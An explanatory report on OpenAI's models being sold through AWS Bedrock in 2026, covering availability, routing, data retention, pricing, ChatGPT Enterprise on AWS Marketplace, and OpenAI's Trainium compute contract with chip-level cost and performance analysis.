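Until then AWS could offer only OpenAI's open-weight models, a family called GPT OSS, which any cloud provider can run. OpenAI does not release its stronger models for download, so customers can use them only through services it has authorised. AWS still offers GPT OSS, and since 28 April 2026 it has added many of the stronger models.

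| Date in 2026 | What AWS added | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|
| 28 April | GPT-5.4, with GPT-5.5 to follow; Codex | Selected customers (limited preview) |
| 1 June | GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Codex | All customers |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | All customers |
| 11 August | GPT-5.6 Cyber, and GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defensive security work | Eligible customers |
| 8 September | GPT-6 Astra | All customers |
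| By 1 November | GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol | Customers in supported regions |
| 1 December | GPT-6 Cyber | Eligible customers |

The April entry is based on Axios' *OpenAI to make its models available via Amazon's servers* (2026), and the July to September dates come from Amazon. GPT-6.1 Sol appears in AiSeek's *Amazon Bedrock adds cross-Region OpenAI model access for Canadian organizations* (2026). In the GPT-5.6 family, Sol is for difficult reasoning, Terra for everyday work and Luna for large volumes of simple tasks.

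Developers use the same Codex application or command-line tool as before, but it sends its calls to a model on Bedrock. AWS said in June that customers pay for the tokens they use and don't need a licence for each developer.

### How a request runs

Suppose a manufacturer's finance software asks GPT-6 Astra to summarise a supplier's contract.

1. The software signs the request with the company's AWS credentials, or attaches a Bedrock key. An OpenAI key won't work.
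2. It names the model and a route. A "us" route keeps processing in the United States, and a "global" route lets AWS use any commercial region that has the model.
3. AWS checks that the software has permission to use the model.
4. AWS runs the model on machines that it manages and returns the summary.
5. AWS counts the tokens and adds the charge to the company's AWS bill.

The software can send the request to either of two addresses, or endpoints, which AWS calls Runtime and Mantle. In June AWS told customers to use Mantle. It later opened Runtime to the same OpenAI-style requests, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock expands API support and introduces Cross Region Inferencing* (2026), and now recommends Runtime for new applications.

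| | Runtime | Mantle |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | US or global route | Oregon only |
| GPT-6 Sol and Luna | US or global route | Northern Virginia only |
| Long jobs in the background | No | Yes, depending on data settings |
| Web search run by the service | No | Yes, on some models |
| GPT OSS through the Responses API, OpenAI's newer interface | No | Yes |

The choice of route matters most outside the United States. In June AWS promised that all processing would stay in the region a customer selected. But Runtime does not offer single-region processing for OpenAI's closed models, according to AWS's *Responses API*, and Mantle runs the GPT-6 models only in the two American regions. A German bank therefore has no documented way to guarantee that a GPT-6 request stays in Europe, although a global route might process it there. Canadian customers can send requests from Canada, and AWS will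 process them somewhere in North America.

### What AWS keeps and who can see it

By default, the Responses API on Bedrock stores each request and answer for 30 days, so an application can continue a conversation without resending it. This is a simple form of the stateful arrangement that Amazon and OpenAI promised in February. Bedrock Managed Agents can also resume a failed task or wait for a manager's approval, which the Responses API doesn't do.

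With a global route, AWS stores the conversation in whichever region processed it, so a company with rules about where its data can go has to consider storage as well as processing.

A customer can turn storage off for a single request. AWS says it then keeps nothing, but OpenAI warns in its guide to Bedrock that this setting alone doesn't guarantee zero retention. The stricter option is an account-wide retention mode called "none", which also rules out background jobs. OpenAI refers customers to AWS for the retention rules and exceptions for particular models.

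In both the default mode and "none", AWS does not share the text of requests or answers with OpenAI. AWS has designed Mantle so that its own staff have no technical means of reading customers' data there. If AWS detects apparent child sexual abuse material in an image, however, it may store the material for review and report it to the authorities.

### What Bedrock leaves out

OpenAI's guide compares 25 features of the Responses API. Bedrock lacks 11 of them and offers another, web search, only through Mantle. Bedrock supports text, image and file input, caching, ordinary tool calls and computer use, in which a model operates a screen.

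Some of the missing features are tools that OpenAI runs for the customer:

- a shell, in which the model can run commands
- a search through stored files
- image generation
- connections to remote servers that use the Model Context Protocol.

The Bedrock API lacks some features that OpenAI's own API offers for long tasks. On OpenAI's API, a developer can correct some models in the middle of an answer, let them continue while a slow tool is still running, or have several agents work on one request. The Bedrock API also lacks pro mode.

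These gaps hardly matter for summarising contracts. They matter more to a company that wants an agent to write and run a program, because on Bedrock the company has to supply the machine that runs it. It could use AgentCore for this, or choose Managed Agents, which includes a machine. The missing features therefore give AWS customers a reason to buy a second AWS service, though nothing suggests that the companies left them out for that purpose.

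### Prices

OpenAI models cost the same on Bedrock as they do directly from OpenAI, at least in commercial regions and for equivalent services. AWS has matched OpenAI's price changes on the day OpenAI announced them. On 30 July, AWS cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% and that of Terra by 20%. On 21 August, the price of GPT-5.6 Sol fell to $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, according to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026). The percentage cuts it gives imply earlier prices of $5 and $30. AWS guaranteed the lower prices only until 21 November.

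The route affects the price too. AWS's *GPT-6 Astra*, the model's reference page, lists these prices per million tokens for long inputs:

| Route | Input | Writing to the cache | Reading from the cache | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | $20.00 | $25.00 | $2.00 | $75.00 |
| US only or one region | $22.00 | $27.50 | $2.20 | $82.50 |

Restricting where Astra runs therefore adds 10% to the price. OpenAI charges the same rates for its own regional processing, so the increase isn't an extra fee for using AWS.

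A lawyer who submits 600,000 tokens of contracts and receives a 4,000-token answer would pay $12.30 on the global route ($12.00 for input and $0.30 for output) or $13.53 on the US route. Two such questions about the same contracts would cost $24.60 on the global route without caching. With caching, the first would cost $15.30, because writing to the cache costs more than ordinary input, and the second about $1.50, for a total of $16.80, or about a third less. The price list describes a 30-minute cache, so a lawyer who waits longer than that to ask the second question may have to pay for the contracts again.

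Output tokens cost nearly four times as much as input tokens and include reasoning that the customer may never read. Classmethod's *I Tried Out OpenAI GPT-6 Astra, Now Generally Available on Amazon Bedrock* describes a test in which a 16-token question produced 1,010 output tokens, including 145 reasoning tokens.

If prices are equal, the main financial reason to buy through AWS is that it helps the customer meet a spending commitment it has already made. Large companies often promise to spend a certain amount with AWS in return for a discount, and AWS's *GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4, and Codex from OpenAI are now generally available* (2026) confirmed that OpenAI's models count towards that amount. Suppose the manufacturer has promised $2 million this year but will otherwise use only $1.7 million. If it buys $300,000 of model use directly from OpenAI and still has to pay AWS the shortfall, it spends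 $2.3 million. If it buys the same use through Bedrock, it spends $2 million. A company that already expects to exceed its commitment gains nothing this way.

### ChatGPT Enterprise on AWS Marketplace

On 9 November OpenAI extended this advantage to people who don't write software. It listed ChatGPT Enterprise, the version of ChatGPT for large organisations, on AWS Marketplace, where companies buy other firms' products through their AWS accounts. Eligible purchases count towards AWS commitments. Some customers can also buy versions for healthcare and financial services, according to Newsroom America's *ChatGPT Enterprise Launches in AWS Marketplace* (2026).

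Unlike the models on Bedrock, this product has no documented gaps. OpenAI promises Marketplace customers the same features as direct customers, at the same time. AWS Marketplace provides a way to pay for OpenAI's product, whereas on Bedrock AWS has to reproduce OpenAI's API on its own systems.

Unlike with Frontier, AWS has no exclusive right to sell ChatGPT Enterprise. *OpenAI's AWS, Oracle And Google Cloud Marketplace Strategy* (Haranas, 2026) reports that OpenAI also started selling through the Google and Oracle marketplaces in 2026. Colleen Kapase, who manages OpenAI's partnerships, pointed to the large budgets that customers had already committed to the cloud providers. She said business was growing through AWS and Oracle and that OpenAI was only starting with Google.

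### The December additions

At re:Invent on 1 December, the two companies focused on computer security. Eligible AWS customers gained access to GPT-6 Cyber, a model for finding exploitable flaws in software, through OpenAI's Daybreak programme. The bank JPMorgan Chase is using OpenAI's security models on Bedrock to test its defences by attacking its own systems. A newer version, GPT-6.2 Cyber, is due soon. Altman said on stage that OpenAI aims to release its security models on Bedrock on the same day as on its own platform (Mzekandaba, 2026, *AWS, OpenAI team up on cyber security*).

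OpenAI is also paying for up to $25 million in AWS credits for organisations in essential services. Each can receive $50,000, so the full sum would cover 500 organisations. They can spend the credits only on qualifying Daybreak models on Bedrock, and only until 31 March 2027, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI and AWS Expand Partnership With Cyber Models on Bedrock* (2026). OpenAI is in effect subsidising a four-month trial of its own models, billed through AWS.

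The third addition is a team of engineers from AWS, OpenAI and the OpenAI Deployment Company who will work inside customers' AWS environments. 최 (2026) reported on a Korean news site that customers keep control of their data and systems, and can continue running the finished application in their AWS accounts after the engineers leave (*AWS·오픈AI, 보안 AI 협력 강화⋯취약점 대응에 최대 2500만달러 지원*). Neither the price nor the number of engineers is public.

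### OpenAI's growth on Bedrock

In its re:Invent post, OpenAI wrote that "in less than 6 months running on Bedrock", its models "have grown faster than any other provider". It did not specify the measure, which could be revenue, tokens, requests or customers. These can grow at very different rates. After the 80% price cut, for example, use of GPT-5.6 Luna could quadruple while revenue from it fell by a fifth.

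The period is also slightly unclear. The post appeared seven months after the limited preview began and exactly six months after the general release, so OpenAI probably counted from the general release. It might have measured the other developers over the same months or over their own first six months on Bedrock.

The starting point matters even more, because OpenAI's closed models had almost no use on Bedrock before June, when only selected customers had access. Suppose one developer's monthly sales there rise from $1 million to $20 million, while another's rise from $400 million to $600 million. The first has grown 20-fold and the second by half, but the second has added more than ten times as much revenue. OpenAI's statement would be true of the first developer if OpenAI was measuring growth in percentages, and of the second if it was measuring growth in dollars.

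OpenAI must have relied on information from AWS for the comparison, because only AWS can see how much customers use each developer's models. That makes the statement more credible than an ordinary boast. But neither company has published OpenAI's sales on Bedrock, its share of use there or the figures for other developers. It is also unknown whether the comparison includes GPT OSS or Amazon's own use of OpenAI's models. OpenAI's best-known user figures don't show how much its models are used on Bedrock, because the 5 million weekly users of Codex it reported in June and the 1.2 billion users of ChatGPT include people who aren't AWS customers.

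Other evidence suggests that demand for OpenAI's models on Bedrock is real but initially trailed demand for rival models. *OpenAI's AWS Push Comes As Customers Embrace Rivals*, Perloff's article for The Information about the new partnership, reported that six firms that use AWS or advise its customers said they and their clients were happy with the models already on Bedrock, including Anthropic's and Amazon's. Some said they might evaluate OpenAI's. In June OpenAI quoted the design software company Autodesk as saying its teams were "evaluating" the models, and by December Autodesk was among the named customers running OpenAI workloads on Bedrock. Altman said at re:Invent that demand had exceeded OpenAI's already high expectations.

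The statement most likely means that use of OpenAI's models on Bedrock grew by a very large percentage from a very small base. It isn't enough to judge whether OpenAI has overtaken any established developer there.

### Custom models for Amazon's applications

Under the February agreement, OpenAI and Amazon would also develop customised models for Amazon's own "customer-facing applications". Customising usually means training an existing model further on examples of the work it will do. For an online shop, the examples might be customers' questions about products and the answers that helped them.

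Nine months later, neither company appears to have named an application that uses such a model, released one or given a date. Amazon does use OpenAI's technology in other ways.

| Use at Amazon | OpenAI product | Customised for Amazon? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS engineers build internal tools and review code | Codex | No sign of it | In use |
| AWS security teams find and fix vulnerabilities | GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-5.6 Sol | No sign of it | In use since August or earlier |
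| AWS Continuum, a security service for customers, checks code | GPT-6 Cyber and GPT-6.2 Cyber | No sign of it | Planned |
| Amazon's customer-facing applications | Custom models | Yes, under the February agreement | Nothing announced |

Continuum comes closest to fulfilling the promise because AWS's customers use it directly, but eligible customers can also get the models AWS plans to use in it on Bedrock. Amazon could already be using an undisclosed custom model, since companies don't always say which model a feature uses.

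A custom OpenAI model would also have to compete with Amazon's own. Perloff describes Amazon's Nova models as budget-friendly. On 1 December AWS added Ergo, its first internally developed open-weight model, with 1.1 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). Haranas (2026) reported in *AWS re:Invent 2026 Wrap-Up* that AWS designed Ergo for agents, software development and other long tasks. AWS sells OpenAI's models and Codex for much of the same work. On Bedrock, Ergo runs on Trainium3 chips and produces more than 400 tokens a second, so a 2,000-token answer takes about five seconds. Customers can also download Ergo and run it on their own machines.

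For a shopping or support application with millions of users, Amazon would have good reasons to prefer Nova or Ergo, because it controls those models and doesn't pay another developer to use them. An OpenAI model would have to be good enough to justify what Amazon has agreed to pay for it, which is undisclosed. AWS's partner chief, Ruba Borno, has said that Bedrock carries over a hundred models and that "there isn't one model to rule them all" (Haranas, 2026, *AWS Rejects AI Model Monopoly, Backs OpenAI And Anthropic Models*). If Amazon's product teams take the same view, they may use a custom OpenAI model for a few difficult tasks and Amazon's cheaper models for the rest.

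## OpenAI's purchase of computing from AWS and the 2 gigawatts of Trainium

Running the OpenAI models that AWS sells takes chips, and OpenAI needs far more of them to train its models and serve ChatGPT. In February 2026 it agreed to rent a large amount of that computing from AWS, much of it on chips that Amazon designs. By December, OpenAI had barely begun to use that part of the deal, if at all.

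### The $38 billion contract and the $100 billion expansion

In a November 2025 contract, OpenAI agreed to spend $38 billion with AWS over seven years, an average of about $5.4 billion a year. The companies said then that AWS would supply Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, and that they aimed to have all the capacity running by the end of 2026, with room to add more later. A month later, *AWS Trainium3 Deep Dive* (Patel, Nishball and Chu, 2025), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, reported that the cluster AWS was building consists of GB300s, which OpenAI connects with its own network protocol instead of the one AWS normally uses.

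The February deal added $100 billion over eight years. OpenAI wrote that this expansion "includes" a commitment to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity, but did not say that the whole $100 billion would be spent on Trainium. Some of it could pay for more Nvidia chips, storage, or the ordinary processors on which agents run their programs.

The announcement also leaves open whether the eight years start at signing or when AWS delivers the first chips, and whether the 2 gigawatts cover only the servers or the whole data centre, including cooling. Both points affect the price.

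### The price of a gigawatt

Simple division gives a starting point:

$100 billion ÷ (8 years × 2 gigawatts) = $6.25 billion for each gigawatt-year

A gigawatt-year is the use of one gigawatt of capacity for one year. The figure would be right if OpenAI spent the entire sum on Trainium and had all 2 gigawatts from the first day. Amazon (2026) told investors in April that OpenAI's use "begins ramping in 2027", so OpenAI won't have all the capacity that early. A slow start raises the price per gigawatt-year because the same money buys fewer of them, while spending part of the money on other things lowers that price.

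| Assumptions | Gigawatt-years of Trainium | Price of each |
|---|---|---|
| All $100 billion buys Trainium, at full capacity throughout | 16 | $6.25 billion |
| All $100 billion buys Trainium; none in the first year, a steady rise over two years, then five years at full capacity | 12 | $8.33 billion |
| The same rise, but only $70 billion buys Trainium | 12 | $5.83 billion |

The ramp and the $70 billion are guesses, since the companies have published neither. One correction would raise the $6.25 billion figure and the other would lower it, each by billions of dollars a year, so the figure could be wrong by a third either way.

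### Training, inference and the speed of memory

Trainium chips handle both training and inference. In training, thousands of chips work on one model for weeks and constantly exchange results, so a slow link or a faulty chip can delay all the others. Inference requests are separate and are answered by many smaller groups of chips. The operator cares about the cost of each answer and how long the user waits.

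Inference has two stages, as Dotson (2026) explains in *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*. In the first, prefill, the chip processes the whole prompt at once, which takes a lot of computation. In the second, decode, it produces the answer one token at a time. The chip must read the model's parameters from memory again for every token, so memory speed usually limits how fast decode runs.

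If a model uses 50 billion parameters for each token and each parameter takes up half a byte, the chip has to read 25 gigabytes per token. A Trainium3 chip reads 4.9 terabytes a second, so a single chip could produce at most 196 tokens a second for one user (4,900 ÷ 25), however fast it calculates. Operators get around this limit by splitting the model across many chips, each of which reads only its own part, and by using each reading to serve many users' requests.

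### How a Trainium chip works

Annapurna Labs, Amazon's chip design group, built Trainium for these calculations alone, while Nvidia's chips descend from graphics processors. Patel and colleagues describe eight large cores in each Trainium3 package. Every core contains four kinds of engine:

- a tensor engine, which multiplies large grids of numbers and does more than 80% of the work in a modern language model
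- a vector engine, for steps in which each result depends on many inputs, such as working out how much weight to give each earlier word
- a scalar engine, which applies one operation to each number separately
- small general-purpose processors, which can run any other code a developer writes.

The tensor engine is a systolic array, a grid of multipliers that pass numbers directly to their neighbours. The chip uses each number in many multiplications before fetching another. An Nvidia chip divides the work among many smaller cores, and coordinating them adds some overhead. Trainium also has separate circuits for exchanging data with other chips. On Nvidia's chips, the same cores calculate and communicate, so engineers have to decide how many to assign to each task.

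The links between chips matter because the largest models don't fit on one chip. Most of these models are now mixtures of experts, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the model, and those parts may be on different chips. Trainium2 connected each chip mainly to its neighbours, which causes congestion when every chip has to exchange data with every other. AWS therefore added switches for Trainium3.

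AWS offers Trainium3 chips in two sizes of system. The smaller system links 64 chips and uses air cooling, so AWS can install it in older data centres. The larger links 144 chips and needs liquid cooling. In December 2025, Patel and colleagues expected most Trainium3 chips deployed in 2026 to go into the smaller system, which they thought would be enough for models of 2 to 3 trillion parameters. The larger system has a clear advantage for models above about 4 trillion parameters.

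### Trainium3 and Trainium4

OpenAI's commitment covers both Trainium3 and Trainium4. Amazon (2026) compared the two generations in its February results. The absolute figures below for Trainium4 follow from those ratios and the Trainium3 specifications in EconoTimes' *AWS Trainium3 Leads Nvidia GB300 by 4% in AgentX Benchmark* (2026). One petaflop is a million billion calculations a second.

| | Trainium3 | Trainium4 |
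|---|---|---|
| Computing speed with 4-bit numbers | 2.52 petaflops | About 15 petaflops (6 times) |
| Memory | 144 gigabytes | 288 gigabytes (twice) |
| Memory speed | 4.9 terabytes a second | About 20 terabytes a second (4 times) |
| Link to other chips in the system | 1.2 terabytes a second each way | Undisclosed |
| Type of link | PCIe, a standard connection inside computers | Two versions: UALink, an industry standard, and Nvidia's NVLink |
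| Availability | In use | Second half of 2027 |

SemiAnalysis's 2025 research described the two types of link for Trainium4, and Patel and colleagues expected the NVLink version to take longer. At re:Invent in December 2026, Amazon raised its estimate of computing speed to 10 times Trainium3's and gave the launch date in the table, according to 金融界's *亚马逊(AMZN.US)AI布局全面提速* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. The report does not mention a matching increase in memory speed. If the memory is still four times as fast as Trainium3's, decode would speed up by much less than a factor of 10.

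The launch date also affects how much computing OpenAI gets. If its use of Trainium starts to rise in early 2027, the first chips will have to be Trainium3. Trainium4 should provide much more computing per gigawatt. Even if each Trainium4 chip draws twice as much power as a Trainium3, a gigawatt of them would perform three to five times as many 4-bit calculations. OpenAI would therefore benefit from using Trainium4 for as much of its 2 gigawatts as possible, but the companies haven't said how they will divide the capacity or whether the two chips cost the same per gigawatt.

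### What 4-bit arithmetic saves and loses

A computer normally uses 16 or 32 bits for each number in a calculation, but AI models can work with much less precise numbers. An 8-bit format, FP8, can represent at most 256 different values, and a 4-bit format, FP4, only 16. Halving the bits halves the memory a model occupies and the time needed to read it from memory. On a suitable chip, it also speeds up the calculation.

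Sixteen values are too few to cover both large and small numbers, so the chip divides the numbers into blocks and gives each block a scale that multiplies all its values. The standard FP4 values are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, with negative versions. Suppose the largest number in a block is 7.2.

Trainium3 supports an industry format in which 32 numbers share a scale that must be a power of two. The nearest available value to 7.2 is 6 with a scale of 1 and 8 with a scale of 2, so the smallest possible error is 0.8. Nvidia's format, NVFP4, uses blocks of 16 numbers and allows finer scales, such as 1.25, which makes 7.5 available and reduces the error to 0.3. One such error is harmless, but a model makes billions of these calculations for each token, and Patel and colleagues expected Trainium3 to need more elaborate techniques to preserve quality.

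Trainium3 is also limited because it calculates no faster in FP4 than in FP8. Storing parameters in 4 bits still speeds up decode, which depends on memory speed, because the chip can read them twice as fast as 8-bit parameters and then convert them to FP8 on the chip. This doesn't help prefill. The big increase in FP4 speed planned for Trainium4 would remove this limitation.

The format matters more for training. According to Patel and colleagues, some leading laboratories already used NVFP4 for part of the training calculation in late 2025, but not for the step that works out how to correct the model. If OpenAI trains this way, it would have to change its method to train on Trainium3.

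### SemiAnalysis's test against Nvidia's GB300

Amazon claimed 30 to 40% better price performance without naming a comparison or providing a test. Nine months later, SemiAnalysis published independent measurements using AgentX, a benchmark that Quilici, Shan and Ibarra introduced in August (*AgentX*, 2026) and that anyone can download and run.

AgentX replays real sessions of a coding agent. The history grows with each step, so most of each request comes from a cache, as SemiAnalysis explains on its results page, *GLM 5.3 744B · Performance per Dollar*. Faisal (2026) reports in *Amazon's Trainium3 Beats Nvidia's GB300 on Cost in New Agent Benchmark* that the Trainium3 test used 393 user-shared sessions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. A typical request had about 142,000 input tokens and 444 output tokens. The chips ran GLM-5.2/5.3, a Chinese model with 744 billion parameters, in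 FP4.

This workload is close to what OpenAI plans to run on Trainium, since the February announcement listed agent services among the main uses. SemiAnalysis measured how many tokens each system processed per dollar a large cloud company spends to own and run the chips. It repeated the measurement at different response speeds, because a system that answers each user faster can serve fewer users at once.

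The table shows Trainium3's result as a multiple of the GB300's. The last column multiplies that multiple by the ratio of the chips' hourly costs, $1.05 for Trainium3 and $2.31 for the GB300, to compare the work each chip did regardless of cost.

| Tokens per second for each user | Work per dollar | Work per chip |
|---|---|---|
| About 140 | 1.98 | 0.90 |
| About 190 | 2.18 | 0.99 |
| About 250 | 2.28 | 1.04 |
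| About 350 | 2.01 | 0.91 |

A Trainium3 chip did roughly as much work as a GB300, and nearly all its advantage came from costing less than half as much. This explains why EconoTimes could report that Trainium3 led by 4% and delivered 2.28 times the performance per dollar.

Matching the GB300 is still notable because Trainium3's peak FP8 speed is only about half that of Nvidia's chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon launches Trainium3 AI accelerator*. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) found that Trainium3 can reach its full memory speed even when it moves data in small pieces, which Nvidia's chips can't do. Because so much of the input was already in the cache, memory speed would have mattered more than peak calculation speed.

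The test has several weaknesses as a guide to OpenAI's costs. Trainium3 took longer to start answering. For the slowest tenth of requests, users waited at least 4.5 seconds for the first token, against 1.8 seconds on the GB300. Chen and colleagues also saw room for improvement here. The difference would be noticeable in a ChatGPT conversation, but not in a coding agent's hour-long task.

Amazon submitted the results, and its engineers helped validate SemiAnalysis's separate experiments on the chip's design. SemiAnalysis called the figures a preview that might change. The test used the chip version codenamed PDS, the air-cooled system of up to 64 chips, so the results may not carry over to the 144-chip system. It covered only inference, on a model that OpenAI didn't make.

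Trainium will also be competing with newer chips than the GB300 by the time OpenAI's use of it rises. Chen and colleagues found Trainium3 cheaper per unit of work than every other chip except Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin. Faisal reported that, by Nvidia's own figures, Vera Rubin produces 3.3 times as many tokens per dollar as Trainium3. Trainium4 would have to make up that difference.

OpenAI pays AWS's price, which includes AWS's profit. Suppose AWS rented out a GB300 at its cost of $2.31 an hour and a Trainium3 did the same amount of work. To give the customer 30 to 40% more work per dollar, as Jassy claimed, AWS could charge $1.65 to $1.78 an hour for the Trainium3, well above its estimated cost of $1.05. The test makes Jassy's figure plausible and suggests that AWS could deliver it while keeping a good part of the saving.

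### How many chips 2 gigawatts could power

AWS says its Trainium3 servers deliver up to four times the performance per watt of Trainium2 servers, but this ratio doesn't give the power draw in watts. Nvidia's systems provide a rough guide. A rack of 72 GB200 or GB300 chips draws about 120 to 140 kilowatts, or 1.7 to 1.9 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the processors and switches but not of the building's cooling. A Trainium3 chip has a lower peak speed and probably draws less, so a reasonable range is 1 to 2 kilowatts per chip, including its share of the other equipment and cooling.

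SemiAnalysis estimates that a chip costs AWS $1.05 an hour, or $9,198 if it runs all year. Multiplying this by the number of chips in a gigawatt gives the amount AWS would have to charge per gigawatt each year to cover its costs.

| Power per chip, all included | Trainium3 chips in 2 gigawatts | AWS's cost per gigawatt-year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 kilowatt | 2 million | $9.2 billion |
| 1.5 kilowatts | 1.33 million | $6.1 billion |
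| 2 kilowatts | 1 million | $4.6 billion |

If each chip needed only 1 kilowatt, AWS would lose money at every price worked out earlier ($5.8 billion to $8.3 billion per gigawatt-year). The total is therefore more likely to be 1 million to 1.4 million chips, which would fill about 7,000 to 9,700 of the larger systems at 144 chips each.

The real number will be lower if Trainium4 takes up much of the capacity and draws more power per chip. Trainium4's cost will also differ, so the calculation applies only to a contract filled entirely with Trainium3.

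### Moving OpenAI's models from Nvidia chips

OpenAI can copy a model's parameters to any chip with enough memory, but adapting the software that uses them to run calculations on the chip is harder. Developers have spent nearly two decades building such software on CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a program that is fast on an Nvidia chip can be slow or useless on Trainium.

For a large model, OpenAI's engineers would have to do at least the following:

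- convert or rewrite the kernels, the small programs that carry out each calculation on the chip
- divide the model among Trainium's cores and chips in a way that suits AWS's links
- convert any parameters in Nvidia's FP4 format
- replace or adapt the network protocol that OpenAI uses on its Nvidia cluster at AWS
- check that the model gives equally good answers afterwards.

Amazon offers two ways to do this, which TechSpot's *Amazon will sell its Trainium AI chips directly to customers* (2026) calls easy mode and hard mode. Easy mode automatically converts software written in PyTorch, the most widely used AI programming framework. Hard mode lets engineers control the order of operations and memory use.

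Easy mode has improved a great deal. It used to force researchers to restructure their programs, but now they should in theory only need to change the device name from "cuda" to "neuron", according to *Amazon's Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King* (Chen and Patel, 2026). SemiAnalysis's engineers tried this on Trainium3 for a couple of weeks in October. They liked the experience but ran into several bugs, and judged the software "nowhere close to the maturity of the CUDA ecosystem".

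OpenAI is likely to use hard mode for its main models because small gains are worth a lot at this scale. Ron Diamant, Trainium's chief architect, expects OpenAI and Anthropic to put a lot of effort into "optimizing the last 5% of performance". At $6.25 billion per gigawatt-year, 5% of 2 gigawatts is worth $625 million a year.

The gains can be much larger than 5%. According to Patel and colleagues, AWS said at Trainium3's launch that automatically converted software used 43% of the chip's peak speed in training one family of models, and that hand-written kernels could reach about 60%. At those rates, the same chips would do about 40% more work with hand-written code. These were AWS's own early figures, and automatic conversion has probably improved since.

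The only move to Trainium with a known timeline is much smaller than anything OpenAI would attempt. Reactor, a startup, began moving one model in March 2026 and had it running within a couple of months, with help from a few Amazon employees and many AI agents. Reactor still does most of its work on Nvidia chips. OpenAI has far more engineers, as well as agents that write code, but it also has more models to move and far more users who would notice a fault.

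Inference is an easier first use for Trainium than training, because researchers change a model's design often while they develop it and much less once it is in use. Chen and Patel say that Trainium has long suited inference better than research for this reason. The services that OpenAI named in February, the Stateful Runtime Environment and Frontier, need inference. Amazon said in April that the capacity would also power OpenAI's "frontier models and advanced workloads", which could include training.

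### What OpenAI runs on Trainium now

Neither company has named an OpenAI service that runs on Trainium under the February contract. The cluster that Patel and colleagues described uses Nvidia chips, and Amazon's latest published timetable for OpenAI's Trainium capacity still starts in 2027. OpenAI's engineers are probably adapting and testing software on smaller numbers of Trainium chips, since they could hardly use hundreds of megawatts of capacity next year without doing so.

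Separately, AWS itself runs OpenAI's models for Bedrock customers. It promotes Trainium3 for running the open-weight GPT OSS models. In February, Amazon said that the older Trainium2 handled most of the inference on Bedrock, but this was before OpenAI's closed models arrived there. AWS might now be running GPT-6 on Trainium, Nvidia chips or both, but customers see only the model's name and price.

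### Where the chips will come from

By February Amazon had received 1.4 million Trainium2 chips, and customers had reserved all of them. It expected customers to commit to nearly all its Trainium3 supply by the middle of 2026, and OpenAI's order, signed three weeks later, was presumably one reason. In the 12 months to April Amazon received more than 2.1 million AI chips of all makes, over half of them its own. At that rate, OpenAI's 2 gigawatts would take roughly a year of Trainium deliveries.

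Deliveries have continued at about the same pace. Jassy told investors in October that AWS was installing an AI chip every 14 seconds, and that customers took the capacity almost as fast as AWS could install it, according to 鲍 (2026), in *现金流“烧穿了”！亚马逊电话会*. That rate is about 2.25 million chips a year. If all of them were Trainium3 chips for OpenAI, AWS could install 1.33 million in seven months. But OpenAI has to share them with AWS's other customers, including Anthropic, which may take up to 5 gigawatts.

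Amazon announced better chips in December, but they will add little to supply in early 2027. Trainium4 arrives only in the second half of that year. Trainium3SR, a new system, uses Trainium3 for prefill and a new chip with very fast on-chip memory for decode. Dotson reported that Amazon's Ergo model produces 400 tokens a second on Trainium3 alone and as many as 2,200 on the combined system. Agents would benefit, because each of their steps has to wait for the one before. But the system is in limited preview, and OpenAI did not mention it in its February commitment.

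Amazon also plans to sell Trainium to other companies for their own data centres, starting with complete systems in late 2027, while OpenAI's use is growing. TechSpot reported that Peter DeSantis, who runs Amazon's chip and model work, told Bloomberg the main challenge would be getting enough supply from TSMC, the chips' Taiwanese manufacturer. Unless TSMC makes more chips, these sales would leave fewer for AWS customers.

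Amazon's organisation may worsen that conflict. *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon* (Xie, Ahmad and Chu, 2026) reports that since December 2025 Amazon's chip group has reported to Jassy through DeSantis instead of to the head of AWS, and that it accounts for its own profits. The group therefore has its own reason to find outside buyers. SemiAnalysis estimates that a Trainium3 chip would sell for $20,000 to $25,000, so the 1.33 million chips in the middle estimate would be worth $27 billion to $33 billion.

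OpenAI's contract presumably protects it to some extent, but any delivery dates or penalties for delay are private. Outside sales could also help OpenAI in the long run. More users would find more bugs and write more software for Trainium, and OpenAI might one day buy the chips for data centres that AWS doesn't run, though there is no sign that it has agreed to.

### OpenAI's other computing contracts

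In mid-2025 Microsoft's Azure still accounted for all of OpenAI's cloud spending, more than $10 billion, according to SemiAnalysis' *Amazon’s AI Resurgence*. OpenAI has since spread its orders across many providers.

| Supplier | What OpenAI agreed to | Announced or reported |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | 4.5 gigawatts of data centre capacity, at a reported $300 billion over about five years | July to September 2025 |
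| AMD | 6 gigawatts of AMD's chips | October 2025 |
| Broadcom | 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI designs with Broadcom | October 2025 |
| Microsoft | $250 billion of Azure services | October 2025 |
| AWS | $138 billion in all, including 2 gigawatts of Trainium | November 2025 and February 2026 |

*The Iron(wood) Throne* (Shan, Ibarra and Quilici, 2026) says that OpenAI also uses Google's chips, called TPUs, and cites an OpenAI job advertisement for engineers to write TPU software. OpenAI now also has a working chip of its own, Jalapeño, which SemiAnalysis has tested on the same benchmark as Trainium3. Each extra type of chip gives OpenAI another source of supply and a stronger position in price negotiations, but its engineers have to repeat much of the software work.

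Adding up the gigawatts in the table could count some capacity twice, because some contracts cover buildings and others cover chips. For example, if OpenAI installed AMD or Broadcom chips in a data centre that it rents from Oracle, the same capacity would appear under both contracts.

In October 2025 Altman said that OpenAI had committed to about 30 gigawatts. If the Trainium order came on top of that, it would make up about 6% of the new total. In November, days after OpenAI signed the first AWS contract, he put the cost of all its commitments at about $1.4 trillion over eight years. With the $100 billion from February added, the two AWS contracts make up 9% of a $1.5 trillion total.

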